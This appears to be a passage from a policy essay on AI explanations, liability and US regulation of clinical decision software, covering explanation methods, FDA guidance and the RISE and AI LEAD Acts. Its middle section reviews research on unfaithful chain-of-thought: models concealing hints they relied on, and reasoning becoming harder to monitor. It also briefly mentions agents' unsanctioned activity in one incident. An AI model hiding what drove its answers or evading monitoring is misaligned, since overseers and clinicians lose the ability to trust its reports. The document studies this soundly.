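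Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four other methods on four sets of data. One measure was the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three factors score 0.6. A stricter measure also required each factor to hold the same rank. On a model that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure for the 11 most important words. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to a separate group of users. In 86 per cent of responses, users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

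*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a partial remedy by training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This would spare a hospital some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement also doesn't prove that either explanation is false, since the two may address different questions, as in the loan example.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a vendor's freedom to choose among explanations is harmless when the vendor and the recipient want the same thing, but dangerous when their interests conflict. A complicated model's decision has no single true reason, they say, so the vendor can pick whichever plausible explanation suits it. On a standard set of German credit records, they found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you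 would have received the loan if ..." for each applicant. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but the explanations differed for a patient on whom the models agreed. On breast cancer data, explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues treat a medical software company and the doctors who use its product as cooperating, because both want good diagnoses. The liability proposal would change that, because a good explanation would shift part of the loss from the vendor to the hospital. The vendor would then gain from any list of factors that makes a mistake look detectable in hindsight, including a list of every factor a lawyer might later ask about. A law could limit this by making the vendor commit to an explanation method and baseline before the sale. The vendor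 could still choose among equally accurate models with different explanations, but not after seeing the injury.

Even a faithful explanation may be weak evidence that the person who read it could have done better. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, no kind reliably improved accuracy, but three kinds raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60 per cent. Explanations that did well on standard tests of faithfulness were not rated clearer. Doctors may behave differently from fraud analysts, but if a vendor's lawyer points out that a doctor saw the explanation and felt sure of her decision, this experiment suggests that the explanation may have made her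 more confident without making her more likely to be right.

### Reasoning text from language models

A language model can write its own explanation, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a justification afterwards. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

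- The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can plant something that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model may need to write the text in order to reach its answer, although the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can alter or cut the text and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- The exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see. Researchers can paraphrase the text and check whether the model then performs worse.

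In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions and checked whether reasoning models disclosed the hints they had used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the disclosure rate was as low as 25 per cent for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a hospital, the hint might be a colleague's guess in the notes. If that guess decided the model's diagnosis but the reasoning text cited only the symptoms, the doctor would mistake the diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

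Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and improperly obtained information. Faithfulness varied with the model's design, its training and the kind of hint, so no single percentage describes reasoning models in general. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had already found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than models that do not reason before answering.

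A model's chain of thought can also differ from what it tells the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares how often each acknowledges a hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models almost never mentioned extreme insertions when explaining those changes. A hospital that stores only the final justification may therefore be keeping the less informative record, although some providers restrict access to the reasoning text.

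Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead with hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. This test does not depend on tricking the model.

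In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then take another patient from the same data who differs in no more than two respects. A different language model predicts what the first model will decide about this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

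(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 such pairs from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent, and using the chain of thought instead led to the same conclusion. A model's own explanation was also more informative than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. This suggests that models' explanations draw on some real information about how they decide.

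Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

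This is the best recent evidence that such explanations are worth having, but the readers were language models rather than doctors, and they were asked to predict answers rather than catch wrong ones. Most evidence that reasoning text helps people catch problems comes instead from monitoring AI agents for misconduct. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of reasoning text, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

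The evidence on the newest models is mixed. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that reasoning text was substantially less useful for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, and less faithful in some situations. The model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent Claude models, but its internal tests show improvement in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible, and does not systematically report on faithfulness. No developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and outsiders can't easily repeat the published ones.

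Good results for GPT-5.2 are therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra's explanations are faithful. A vendor that replaces the model in its product needs new evidence of faithfulness, even if the interface looks the same.

### What each record can show in court

A court that doubts the stored explanation can use three other kinds of record relevant to the asthma case, each of which settles a different question.

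| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored explanation | What the doctor had the chance to read | That the model worked that way |
| Input and output log | What data went in and what score came out | Why the model gave that score |
| Rerun of the same version | That this model gives the logged score for the logged data | Why it does so, or what the doctor knew |
| Counterfactual test | Which changes to the record would have changed the score | What the doctor was told, or whether she would have acted on it |

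A log may be enough to settle who is at fault. If a nurse entered the wrong age and the score would otherwise have been right, the hospital is at fault and the quality of the explanation hardly matters. Logs of many patients could also show that people with asthma get lower scores than similar patients without it, although some other difference between the groups might be the cause.

A matching rerun confirms that the log is complete and that the vendor has handed over the right version of the model. A mismatch could mean that the vendor has changed the model or that some input is missing. Many language models choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time, so the court would need many reruns. If the dangerous advice appeared in 3 runs out of 100, that would show that the model could have produced it but usually did not. Each run would also generate new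 reasoning text, which could not stand in for the text that the doctor saw.

The counterfactual test is the most direct check on the explanation. An expert deletes asthma from the patient's record and runs the same version of the model again. An unchanged score suggests that the explanation's asthma line is false but doesn't prove it, because her record may also list an inhaler, and the model may treat either entry as a sign of asthma. If so, deleting one entry changes nothing while the other remains, so the expert has to delete both together to see whether they affect the score.

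The altered record also has to be realistic. The racist classifier that Slack and colleagues built discriminated only when the input looked real, so pairs of real patients make a safer test than invented ones. The examiner should design the tests rather than the vendor, as Bordt and colleagues say. They add that an examiner who can query the system herself should ignore the vendor's explanations, because they add nothing.

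That advice is good for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it goes too far for a negligence claim. A rerun can't show what the doctor had in front of her, which is the central fact in judging her care. Explanations also help an examiner decide where to look. A record with 40 entries has 780 pairs to test and more than a trillion possible combinations. A stored explanation that lists asthma narrows the search to a few tests that an expert could run in an afternoon, and can do so even if its numbers are wrong.

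So an imperfect explanation can still be useful evidence if somebody checks it. O'Shaughnessy quotes the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on statistical tests, that "any single test is rarely sufficient", and suggests that several pieces of evidence, each inconclusive alone, could together justify a decision about a model. An explanation that matches the log, holds up when the model is rerun and correctly predicts the effect of removing asthma deserves much more weight than one that was only shown on screen.

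Courts or regulators may accept explanations without testing whether they are true to the model. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that explanation requirements could become a box-ticking exercise, with legal thresholds in place of scientific standards. A rule that reduced the vendor's share of liability whenever it had supplied an explanation would encourage this. It would be safer to give the vendor credit only for explanations that pass such tests on the version of the model the hospital used, so the vendor would have to keep that version. If the vendor has deleted it, the stored list can still show what the doctor read, but the vendor should not be able to use the list as proof of how the model produced the score.

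## US rules for medical software whose reasoning a clinician can check

US law already reduces regulation for some vendors whose software a doctor can check, but it does not change their liability. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some of this software from the definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a program may be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The United States therefore has ten years' experience of a rule that depends partly on whether users can understand the software.

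### Which software qualifies

A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system such as an electrocardiogram.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
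3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The bar on images and signals keeps much diagnostic AI from being exempt. A program that reads X-rays is a device even if its explanations are perfect, and so is a program that gives its recommendations to patients. Software also stays under regulation if it meets the legal test for the riskiest class of device. The government can bring other exempt software back under regulation by order, after public comment, if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

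Each of the statute's criteria concerns the developer's intentions, which a regulator can determine from the design and label before the software is used on patients. None depends on whether the doctor on duty actually reviewed anything.

### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The statute doesn't define "the basis" for a recommendation, so developers look to FDA guidance, which binds neither them nor the agency. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the statute strictly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm summary, says that critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions that the statute arguably did not support. The criticism has merit on urgent decisions, which the statute's four criteria don't mention.

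The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

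| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user; logic or methods are one thing it could include |
| Data and testing | A plain-language account of the data and the validation studies | The same, with the information most relevant to the decision first |
| Urgent decisions | Software fails both the recommendation criterion and the independent-review criterion | Software fails only the independent-review criterion |
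| A single risk score | Software fails the recommendation criterion and is a device | Software still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if one score is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |

Both versions recommend that the developer state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. The developer should also describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent her own patients, and report how the software performed in clinical studies. All of this is documentation, but the guidance comes closer to an explanation when it recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient, such as missing or unexpected data. It adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient helps a doctor.

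One of the FDA's examples suggests that documentation alone doesn't keep a program from being classified as a device. The program recommends follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the label names the users and the patient population, and the doctor has enough time to review the recommendation. The FDA still considers the program a device because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

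The guidance does not, however, recommend testing whether the displayed variables are the ones the model used. A vendor could follow every recommendation and still display the kind of unfaithful list that LIME or SHAP can produce.

Opaque models can qualify under both versions. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Brendan O'Leary of the FDA said that even deep neural networks could meet the criteria. In the town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (March 2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said that large language models could also meet them if the software sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations.

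A doctor can sometimes check a recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. If a language model recommends a drug and links to the passage in a clinical guideline that supports it, she can read the passage and compare it with her patient. It hardly matters whether the model relied on that passage, because she can judge for herself whether it supports the drug. Faithfulness matters much more for something like the pneumonia score, which rests on patterns in hospital records, because she has no passage to look up and only the list of factors to go on.

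### Urgency and over-reliance

The FDA is concerned about urgent decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, such as sending the asthma patient home because of a low score, or to skip a step the system did not prompt, such as checking the patient's breathing again. The agency holds that urgency makes the bias worse by leaving no time to consider other information.

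In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also warned that a single answer may increase automation bias, since a doctor who sees a list of options has to think about which to choose. The FDA dropped this warning from the 2026 guidance without offering new evidence against it. That seems a mistake for risk scores, because a low score can stop a doctor from investigating further as effectively as an instruction can. On the other hand, under the old rule the FDA treated a simple calculation that doctors could easily check as more suspect than a long list that they could not, unless another FDA policy covered the calculation.

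Neither version specifies how many minutes or hours make a decision urgent. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether a developer could make its software predict further ahead, so the doctor would have time to read the relevant literature, and whether there was a number of hours to aim for. O'Leary replied that there was no single cut-off because it depends on the condition and the setting. In 2026 Deoras said that a program predicting a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours would fail, but some other 24-hour predictions might not.

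The pneumonia system works from the patient's record, so it meets the criterion on images and signals as long as it does not analyse her chest X-ray or continuous readings from an oxygen monitor. In 2022 its risk score would have made it a device. Since the January 2026 revision, the vendor may be able to sell it without FDA review, if the decision to send a patient home is not time-critical. The agency's examples don't settle whether it is. The agency accepts a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, for use in planning, but rejects one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can step up care at once. A score that a doctor reads while deciding whether to discharge a patient falls somewhere between the two.

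The on-screen line about asthma would help the vendor argue for the exemption, because it shows the doctor which variables mattered. The explanation that lets the vendor blame the doctor after the injury could therefore also let the vendor avoid a pre-sale review, where someone might have asked how the model performed on asthma patients.

### Generative AI

The FDA has since turned to generative AI without changing this test. Its page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still listed the January version as final in September 2026. On 18 August, the FDA had issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's paper would rank software by how far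 it directs or replaces the user and how serious the consequences of an error would be. It leaves open which functions are devices.

Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA had received hundreds of comments. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has therefore not reviewed the generative function of any system that doctors already consult.

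The paper is also relevant to how responsibility is divided between the vendor and the model company. Covington reports that the vendor, as the device manufacturer, would have to evaluate the finished product even if another company built the model inside it. The model company could choose to file information about its model with the FDA, and the vendor could refer to that file with the model company's permission. Such files ordinarily let a supplier show trade secrets to the agency without showing them to its customer. The FDA could therefore know more about the model than the vendor does, and far more than the doctor.

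### What the exemption changes

A vendor with exempt software does not need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, and is free from the other federal duties of a device maker, such as reporting injuries to the agency. The vendor decides for itself whether its product meets the criteria, though it can ask the FDA's opinion first and the FDA can disagree later. In most cases, then, a company that benefits from the exemption is the first to judge whether its software tells doctors enough. The guidance says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. But Deoras said in March that the agency has no specific recommendations on what testing would show this, and that it may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies.

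Software that produces a single risk score has weaker protection. It is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The agency could change this policy without Congress's approval.

The exemption changes the definition of a device in a federal regulatory statute. It does not address who pays an injured patient, and negligence and product liability come mostly from state law. The patient in the hospital example can sue the vendor for her $100,000 whether or not its software counts as a device.

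The exemption could even leave a vendor more exposed to liability. Federal law overrides some state injury claims about medical devices. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this can defeat claims about the design and warnings of a device that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A vendor whose software is not a device can't use that defence. This makes little difference in practice, because most devices that need review reach the market by an easier route, which requires showing that they are similar to a product already on sale and generally doesn't provide the defence.

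Exempt status may still influence a lawsuit. To qualify, the vendor must intend that doctors will not rely primarily on its software's recommendations, and it will normally say so on the label. After an injury, the vendor's lawyers can show the jury the label and argue that the doctor relied on the recommendation anyway. A judge would recognize this argument from the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a drug or device can often satisfy its duty to warn a patient by warning her doctor. But if the software gave the doctor no real chance to check the recommendation, the patient's lawyers could use the same label to argue that the vendor avoided federal review based on a false claim.

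### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The exemption rests on the assumption that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on her own judgment. The best-known test of that assumption used image-reading AI, which the exemption would not cover. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

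According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
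|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard AI | 76% | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 62% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | 64% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points, and the explanations recovered about two of them. Even that gain could be chance, since the estimate ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations openly pointed to features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians still did not draw the conclusion the researchers had hoped for, that the model was biased.

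Clinicians may do better in a hospital than in this experiment, where they were answering a survey and had no experience with the model. Some explanations also make errors easier to spot. The words "asthma: lowers risk" state the mistake, whereas a coloured patch on an X-ray leaves the viewer to work out what the model detected there. At the upper end of the estimate, explanations would have undone nearly two thirds of the damage, so the experiment does not prove that they are useless. It does show that trained people cannot be relied on to use a visible clue to an error.

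Later research mostly concerns overall accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about one in six, as at low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with highlighted regions as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding the highlighting raised it to 88.5 per cent, a statistically insignificant gain of about seven correct answers in 875 readings.

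Some of the results in the review favour explanations. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a survey, 97 clinicians gave highlighted images high ratings for clarity and trust. These findings matter to a hospital that wants its doctors to understand and accept a useful tool. Their implications for liability are mixed, because a doctor who trusts the system more may be less likely to overrule it when it is wrong. The fraud analysts whom Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied grew more confident with some explanations without becoming reliably more accurate.

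Doctors do respond to good advice. In the 2025 trial *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made their decisions, and could revise them after consulting an AI system. Their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. The researchers randomized the patient's race and sex and did not compare advice with and without reasons, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have rejected bad advice. But as in the radiology research that Wei and colleagues cite, the doctors judged the case before they saw the AI's advice. That order is worth copying because it also gives the hospital a record of what the advice changed.

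### Reviewing the basis and catching the error

A doctor who could review the basis for a score might still have had no real chance of catching the mistake in it. The exemption depends on typical users and the developer's intent, while a negligence claim depends on the particular doctor, the patient and the time the doctor had. Much of what the guidance recommends is also documentation, which does little to help a doctor judge a single score.

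The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues creates another problem for a vendor, because malpractice law compares a doctor with her competent peers. If a group of working clinicians sees the clue and mostly follows the software anyway, it is hard to call a doctor careless for doing the same. A court that took this evidence seriously would ask how many of her peers would have noticed the error, whereas the AI Colleague model of Wei and colleagues holds the doctor liable for every error.

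Two exclusions make the test fairer to the doctor than this suggests. It excludes urgent decisions, where the FDA expects automation bias to be strongest, and images, which rules out the kind of explanation that failed in the experiment. A rule that shifted liability to doctors should keep at least these two exclusions.

It is also a much better test of the hospital than of the doctor. The people who buy the system have weeks to read the documentation, can bring in a statistician, and can refuse to sign. If they overlook an obvious gap in the testing, they have failed to do due diligence, and it would be reasonable to increase the hospital's share of liability. A doctor who receives the score at the end of a shift has no such opportunity, even though the law may treat her and the hospital as a single defendant.

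To judge the doctor's own decision, a court needs evidence about whether doctors catch the system's errors. A vendor could provide this evidence with a fairly simple trial. The vendor would recruit the kind of doctors the product is meant for, give them cases in which the system is wrong, show half of them the system's reasons, and hold everyone to the time limits of an ordinary shift. If 30 per cent catch the errors without the reasons and 70 per cent with them, it is fair to expect a doctor who sees the reasons to notice an error. If the figures are 30 and 35 per cent, the explanation helps very little. The trial would also have to include cases in which the system is right, because doctors who reject everything would catch every error.

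Such a trial could never include the exact error that later injures someone, because the vendor either hasn't found that error or should have removed it. The vendor can plant errors of the same general kind, and report separate catch rates for those that contradict medical knowledge, like the asthma rule, and those that no doctor could assess, like a link between pneumonia and skin cancer. A high catch rate for the first group would not justify holding a doctor liable for missing an error in the second.

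## Two US Senate bills: the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker that adequately warns the doctor about a drug's risks does not also have to warn the patient. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), a law firm article, explains that doctors have the specialised knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits and deal directly with the patient. The RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would extend something like this rule to AI, with a published description of the model taking the place of the drug's label.

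The sophisticated user rule is closely related. A manufacturer does not have to warn users about a danger that people in their trade already know about, or should know about. In 2008, in *Johnson v. American Standard*, the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a trained air-conditioning technician who said he had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him because technicians with his training could be expected to know about the danger. The rule fits AI badly because doctors know that AI systems make mistakes, but medical training doesn't teach them that one vendor's model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk.

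Both rules concern warnings, so neither normally excuses a defective design. In a design claim, the patient argues that the manufacturer could reasonably have made a safer product, and the doctor's knowledge of the danger is not a defense. If the vendor could have removed the asthma rule with a week's work, warning the doctor does not make it reasonable to leave the rule in. Prescription drugs are a partial exception. Many courts limit design claims against them, partly because changing a drug's molecule makes it a different drug. That reason does not apply to software, which vendors revise all the time.

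### A drug label and a model card

A model card is a public document describing a model's training data, tests, intended uses and limits. The comparison with a drug label is partly valid. Nobody fully understands how some drugs work, but doctors prescribe them because trials have shown that they help certain patients. A model card that reported good results for patients with lung disease could likewise justify relying on a system without explanations of individual scores.

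But the label mostly informs a single decision, whether to prescribe this drug to this patient. A model card informs the hospital's decision to buy the system, but does little to help the doctor judge the new recommendation the system makes for each patient. The learned intermediary rule also assumes that the doctor decides. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability*, another law firm article, warns that companies could lose the defence when AI makes some decisions in place of doctors, for example by identifying normal scans that no doctor then reviews.

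The FDA also reviews a drug's label before the drug goes on sale, but its approval doesn't necessarily protect the maker from liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient keep the damages she had won from a drug maker for an inadequate warning, although the FDA had approved the label. Nobody has to approve a model card, so a law that gave developers immunity for publishing one would protect them better than most makers of brand-name drugs are protected, with weaker evidence that their disclosures were adequate.

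### What a developer must publish under the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025*, S. 2081, on 12 June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to meet these conditions:

1. Before deployment it publishes a model card, and keeps it public.
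2. It also publishes the model specification, which covers the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers.
3. It gives professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it is suited to.

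The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing at the time.

A learned professional is a person with specialised training and a licence, who owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". Doctors, lawyers and engineers would normally qualify, but a recruiter or a member of the public consulting a chatbot would not. A court would probably read the words about independent judgment as a description of the professional's job. If it instead read them as describing how a doctor behaved in the case at hand, a doctor who accepted every score without thinking would not be a learned professional, and the developer would lose its immunity just when she relied on its tool most.

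None of the conditions requires an explanation. The vendor in the hospital example could delete the list of factors from the screen and still qualify, even though only that list might have let the doctor catch the mistake. The FDA's exemption for medical software at least depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The model specification could be informative for a language model, but a risk score trained on hospital records has no system prompt or raters, so its specification might be nearly empty.

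The model card is more useful, but the bill only requires a developer to describe its product "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", so a card with little detail is enough if the whole industry publishes such cards. The documentation for professionals has to cover only known limitations. A vendor that never tested its system on people with asthma therefore has no known asthma-related limitation to disclose, although a good model card would show the gap in testing.

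The vendor must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. Suppose it discovers the asthma rule on 1 March. It has until 31 March to update the documents, and it keeps its immunity for a patient injured on 15 March. If it meets the deadline, it also keeps its immunity for a patient injured in April, even if the product still uses the asthma rule. If it misses the deadline, the April patient has to prove that the missing update caused her injury, which will be hard if nobody at the hospital reads the updates.

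The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, or state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A patient could argue that leaving a known and deadly fault in place for weeks was reckless. But the immunity would still block strict liability claims for defects and claims of ordinary negligence, which is what most injured patients could hope to prove. The bill goes much further than the learned intermediary rule because it would also block claims about design.

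The immunity also applies to claims by people who aren't the professional's clients. If an engineer relies on an AI system's wrong calculation and a bridge falls on a passing boat, the immunity seems to cover the claim against the developer by the boat's owner, who never hired a professional or trusted one's judgment.

### The argument over the RISE Act

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. Lummis said her bill does not create blanket immunity, since developers must disclose their specifications to qualify. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes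 the general case for such a "carrot", which is that a company that does not fear lawsuits can be fully open about its practices.

This argument has some merit. A developer that documents a fault today may be creating evidence that a patient can use against it, and its lawyers know this. The specifications would also be useful to researchers and journalists, whether or not doctors found them useful.

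Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, called the bill timely in a 2025 interview with the news site Cointelegraph, but thought it favoured developers too much. He said it would leave most of the risk with professionals and require little of developers beyond technical transparency. The bill's text supports his view. Lummis's office said the bill clarifies that professionals must verify the system's outputs, but its operative sections only remove the developer as a defendant and give professionals no new duties or protection.

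The harm this causes depends on the error. Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing a case that a language model invented, and the client loses $100,000. The lawyer could have looked the case up in a minute, so the client has a strong claim against the lawyer and hardly needs one against the developer. The RISE Act's reasoning works well here, but it works badly for an error that no professional could have found, because the injured person then has nobody to sue.

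### Developer liability under the AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue in federal court. Durbin argued that the threat of such suits would force companies to develop their products with safety in mind (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

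The developer is liable if any of the following caused the harm:

- It failed to take reasonable care in the design.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The product did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific promise or factual statement about it.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way. Here the developer is strictly liable, however careful it was.

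"Design" includes the choice of training data, the testing, and any unexpected behaviour that appears in the product, so the asthma rule would count as part of it. The patient normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But she doesn't always have to identify the defect. A court may infer one if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully account for it. That would help people injured by opaque systems, who might otherwise need an explanation of the output to prove their case.

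An explanation could help the developer against one kind of claim, failure to warn, because the developer is not liable for failing to warn about a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user of the product. If the ordinary user of a hospital system is a doctor, a line on the screen reading "asthma: lowers risk" might make the danger obvious to her and defeat that claim. The claims about design and defect would remain. This is close to the old division between warnings and design, and limiting the effect of an explanation in this way seems sensible.

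Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states to adopt. Defence lawyers are still wary of it. Drug & Device Law (2025), a product liability defence blog, says the bill adopts familiar doctrines and then "tweaks them in ways that matter". The blog also objects to basing a federal law on findings about chatbot deaths when no court had yet held a company liable for one.

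The AI LEAD Act treats deployers much more leniently than developers. A deployer such as a hospital is liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it in a way that causes the harm. Carelessness alone does not make it liable in this way. A modification is substantial only if it changes what the product is for or how people use it, and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The court must dismiss a hospital that has not modified or misused the system in these ways if the hospital asks to leave the case and the developer is in the case, within the court's reach and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the hospital can be liable for everything the developer would have owed, and may then try to recover the money from the developer.

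Documentation can still shift liability under these rules. If the vendor's manual limits the system to patients without asthma, a doctor who knows this and uses it on an asthma patient may be committing intentional misuse, while a doctor who never opened the manual is careless at worst. Vendors would have an incentive to define the intended use as narrowly as customers will tolerate, but they would remain strictly liable for defects that cause harm through foreseeable misuse.

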